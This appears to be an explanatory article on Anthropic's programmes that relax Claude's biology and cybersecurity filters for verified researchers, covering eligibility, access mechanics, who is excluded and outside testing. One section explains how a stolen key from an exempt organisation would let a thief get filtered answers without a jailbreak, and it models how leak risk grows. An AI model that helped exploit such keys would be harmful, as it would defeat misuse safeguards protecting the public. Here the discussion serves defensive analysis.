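The August announcement also offered scientists cheaper access to Claude, but those who were verified for it still faced the same filters. Anthropic opened 10,000 places on a team plan for scientists, with standard seats free for a year and premium seats, which have five times the usage limits, at $15 a month. To qualify, a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution had to complete a verification form, and could then add the rest of the laboratory. Any researcher could also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

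### What the Life Sciences Verification Program offers

Anthropic says the LSVP gives life-science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models under adjusted safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". The filters therefore stay on but block less. This is closer to the targeted exemptions of 2025 than to the unrestricted models in the safeguards report.

Researchers have no right to an exemption. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company "may offer" programmes with adjusted safeguards for certain dual-use or high-risk work, and each programme has its own eligibility criteria.

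The LSVP is also how researchers get access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The list of covered models doesn't include Fable, but this makes little difference because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different filters.

The inclusion of Opus may be more valuable than it looks. In Anthropic's protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, only 2.5 points more than Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. If the relaxed filters allow such tasks, a laboratory using Opus 5.5 would have nearly all of the newer model's ability at protein design.

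Scientists in other fields may gain very little from an exemption. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its filters on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap of 0.7 points that would hardly justify an application.

Price is unlikely to keep many small laboratories out. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's prices start at $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. A project in which the model reads five million tokens of papers and data and writes half a million would cost about $60 (5 × $8 + 0.5 × $40).

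Confidentiality could be a bigger obstacle. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some companies and hospitals have zero data retention agreements, under which it normally keeps nothing. Anthropic lets eligible members of its cybersecurity programme keep such an agreement for Mythos 5.2, but its product page lists no equivalent for life scientists. A hospital that is not allowed to store patients' data with an outside company could therefore get approval and still be unable to use the model for work involving that data.

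Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs the automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In September the company said it would introduce the system to enterprise customers in phases, starting in the autumn. The system should help large drug companies and hospitals first. A small laboratory may not have suitable infrastructure.

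Some applicants may also hesitate because Anthropic does biology research itself. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*, a Reuters story carried by Business Standard in September 2026, reported that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, had said in June that the company would do preclinical work in areas that traditional drug companies did not find financially attractive. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

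Anthropic therefore decides which biologists get its best model while running its own drug research. There is no evidence that it has favoured its own projects or used an applicant's ideas. But a scientist working on a neglected disease could reasonably want to know who at the company can read the application and the stored conversations. Having an outside body vet applicants would remove much of this concern.

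Anthropic does not appear to have published how many biologists have applied, how many it has approved or how long they waited. Applicants' accounts are also hard to find, so outsiders can't tell whether the programme approves most qualified scientists within days or turns most of them away. Numbers broken down by type of applicant would be especially useful, because the overall approval rate could be high even if almost all the approved applicants were large companies.

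### Approved but still blocked

An approved researcher who uses Anthropic's developer console may not notice any change at first. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says that after approval for a verification programme, Anthropic issues a "grant" to the organisation, and an administrator must attach it to a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members. Some programmes do not work in the default workspace, so the administrator has to create a new one and add the approved users.

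Ordinary organisation members cannot view or manage grants, so a researcher who is still blocked a week after approval may unknowingly be waiting for a colleague in IT. Some programmes also limit the number of users. If an organisation exceeds the limit, even by one person, all its assigned workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Claude itself can also refuse requests even with an exemption, so scientists who are still refused after approval should check the stop reason before concluding that the exemption has failed.

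### How security researchers apply

Anthropic has a similar programme for cybersecurity, with three levels of access. The help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them in detail.

| Level | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | organisations | 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
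| Specialized Access | organisations | 25 | none |

An independent security researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply for the first level by describing the work and providing a government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. All three levels include Mythos 5.2. Members must accept data retention unless their organisation already has an exemption from it for Fable or Mythos. Anthropic warns that classifiers may still block members' permitted work and that Claude may refuse it.

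Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. None of this helps a biologist, because the programme relaxes only the cybersecurity filters.

The lowest level is still a useful model for biology because it separates routine defensive work from the most dangerous techniques and is open to individuals. A biology programme could likewise let an independent scientist discuss standard laboratory methods after an identity check, but require an institution's backing for work that makes viruses more transmissible.

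### Who is left out

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for giving access through institutions. It proposes a system for biology modelled on the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify customers' identities and then monitor their transactions. The system would need both steps because an identity check alone would miss a verified scientist who gradually turned to misuse, while monitoring alone could detect suspicious questions but not establish who had asked them. Universities and other research institutions would check identities because they already vet scientists through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews.

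This is sensible because a university's biosafety committee may already have inspected a laboratory and approved its experiments, whereas Anthropic would have only a form and some documents.

Independent researchers, members of community laboratories and founders of very small companies may be good scientists but have no institution to vouch for them. Students can be unable to get access even at a university. A doctoral student, for instance, can join the team plan for scientists only if the head of the laboratory signs up first.

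It is less clear whether the LSVP excludes individuals. Anthropic writes on its product page that it provides Mythos 5.2 to "vetted organizations", but individual security researchers can get the model too, so the phrase is not a reliable guide. The description of the LSVP as a programme for professionals suggests it is not meant for undergraduates. A student who needs help with a virology course would gain more from better filters on the public models than from an exemption.

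Some chemists may also be ineligible for an exemption. Fable's filters cover chemistry as well as biology, but the new programme's name and description mention only the life sciences. A chemist who develops medicines would presumably qualify, but one who works on pesticides or industrial solvents might not.

An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons the company might refuse an organisation, including the local legal environment, the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. If Anthropic applies similar rules in biology, it could refuse a careful virologist because of the country they work in.

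Such rules are unfair to individuals, but they address a danger that institutional vetting does not. Anthropic's September threat report describes five research efforts that could have supported weapons programmes. They involved working scientists, and a military institute was due to carry out some of the research. An employer's endorsement helps to exclude impostors and lone amateurs, but it offers no protection if the employer is running the weapons programme.

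Researchers can also miss out on an exemption because of how their institution buys Claude. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service cannot join the cybersecurity programme, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. If the biology programme needs the same review, a university that buys Claude through Bedrock would face the same problem.

### Stolen keys

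Every exemption creates a new target for thieves. Developers' software typically identifies itself to Claude with an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password. Someone who stole an exempt laboratory's key could ask questions the filters would normally block, without needing a jailbreak.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says it pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, especially markets selling keys from exempt organisations. It thought attackers were unlikely to exploit exemptions to get sustained help with a weapon.

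That judgment becomes harder to maintain as the number of exempt organisations grows. If each of n organisations has an independent chance q of leaking a key in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the chance that an exempt organisation leaks its key in a given year, is 1%. With ten exempt organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% a year. With 100 it is 63%, and with 1,000 a leak is almost certain. The 1% is invented, but any small risk grows in the same way as organisations are added, so a programme large enough to serve most biologists has to assume that some keys will leak.

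Most leaked keys would not lead to a weapon. The thief would have to want to build one, or sell the key to someone who did, and then get enough help before Anthropic noticed. The cybersecurity programme limits that time by requiring members to replace keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys, and members will need a login method that resists phishing.

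A seven-day limit would seriously hinder the slow, non-expert attacker Anthropic had in mind in 2025. But Anthropic admitted in the same report that such a person might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help. An expert team might need only a few answers. To stop these attackers, Anthropic would have to detect the theft within hours.

Stricter security requirements also exclude some honest applicants. For the two higher levels of the cybersecurity programme, organisations must attest that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks. A drug company probably does all this already, but a four-person laboratory that uses personal laptops probably doesn't, and similar rules in biology would exclude it even if its research were harmless.

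### Access for outside testers

Testers who want to measure what Claude can do without filters need a different kind of access, which Anthropic sometimes arranges before a release. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company gave outside reviewers a version close to the final Mythos 5.1 to assess several risks, including that of the model acting autonomously. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

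The reviewers want outsiders to check Anthropic's main claims in this area, because the company relied largely on subjective evidence and was less confident in its conclusion than before. An outside check would also help settle the dispute over the blocks. If an independent team found that Mythos gives weapons developers little help, the case for broad filters would be weaker. Evidence that it helps them a lot would give biologists a better reason to accept the filters.

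A testing group with biologists on its staff might qualify for the LSVP, but the programme only loosens the filters, so they could still block some of the test questions.

### Options without an exemption

People without an exemption can report requests that the filters blocked by mistake. Anthropic's apps have a thumbs-down button for reporting problems, and Anthropic asked developers on a 2025 help page to contact its API support team about mistaken blocks.

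The official way to get an answer is to use a less restricted Claude model, such as Opus 5, the fallback for Fable. This is enough for most coursework and occasional questions, but much less satisfactory for a biologist who runs into the filters every day.
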